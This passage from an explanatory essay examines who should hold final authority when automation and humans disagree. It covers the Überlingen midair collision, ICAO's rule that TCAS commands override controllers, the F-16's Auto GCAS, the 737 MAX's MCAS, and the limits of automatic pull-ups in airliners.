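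The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, with some of his equipment down for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his order without knowing about the TCAS instruction, while the 757's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

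Either set of orders would probably have worked by itself.

| | 757 stays level | 757 descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev descends** | They miss, as the controller intended | They collide |
| **Tupolev climbs** | They miss | They miss, as TCAS intended |

The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the 757 if the 757 had stayed level. The danger arose because the two aircraft were following different plans.

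Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, blamed the late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS command. They also found that the international rules, the manufacturer's guidance and the airlines' procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described following air traffic control as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. A crew with seconds to decide could easily read that as an instruction to obey the controller. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew followed the controller instead of TCAS.

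In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow the TCAS command even if a controller says the opposite. Once pilots report the command, the controller must stop giving them instructions that affect their flight path until the conflict is over. TCAS takes priority because it has coordinated its command with the other aircraft, whereas the controller may not know that a command exists.

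A rule on final authority therefore has to cover what happens when two sources disagree. The pilots at Überlingen were in command, but that didn't help because they did not know which order to trust. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by flying the manoeuvre itself instead of giving the pilot another instruction. NLR notes that pilots are adamant about keeping final authority. F-16 pilots do keep it in one sense, since they can disable the system, but they have to decide that before the emergency, when there is time to think.

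### Sensors that can be relied on and a safe way out

Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than most automation because the ground doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance. It still depends on accurate position data and on a map that may lack a new mast. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because the system has to allow for what another pilot might do next. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force is adding a version that avoids midair collisions.

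The recovery is also nearly always safe. An unnecessary pull-up may annoy the pilot, but it takes the aircraft away from the ground. MCAS on the 737 MAX also had one narrow task and acted in short bursts, but its mistaken interventions pushed the nose towards the ground. A narrow task and brief interventions therefore don't make a system safe if its trigger is unreliable and its manoeuvre is dangerous when performed in error. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) falls between the two, because needless braking is harmless on an empty road but dangerous with a lorry close behind.

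NLR reports that engineers see no reason why airliners could not carry similar technology. But an airliner's structure typically has to withstand only 2.5 g, which leaves about 1.5 g to curve its path, compared with 4 g for the F-16. From the same speed and dive angle, it would lose about 2.7 times as much height, or nearly 570 metres instead of 210. The system would therefore have to act earlier, when the crew might still have the situation under control. In a narrow valley, a straight pull-up might not clear the ridge, so the system would have to evaluate turns as well as climbs. A turn is safe only if the system has the aircraft's position right and an accurate map of the terrain on both sides.
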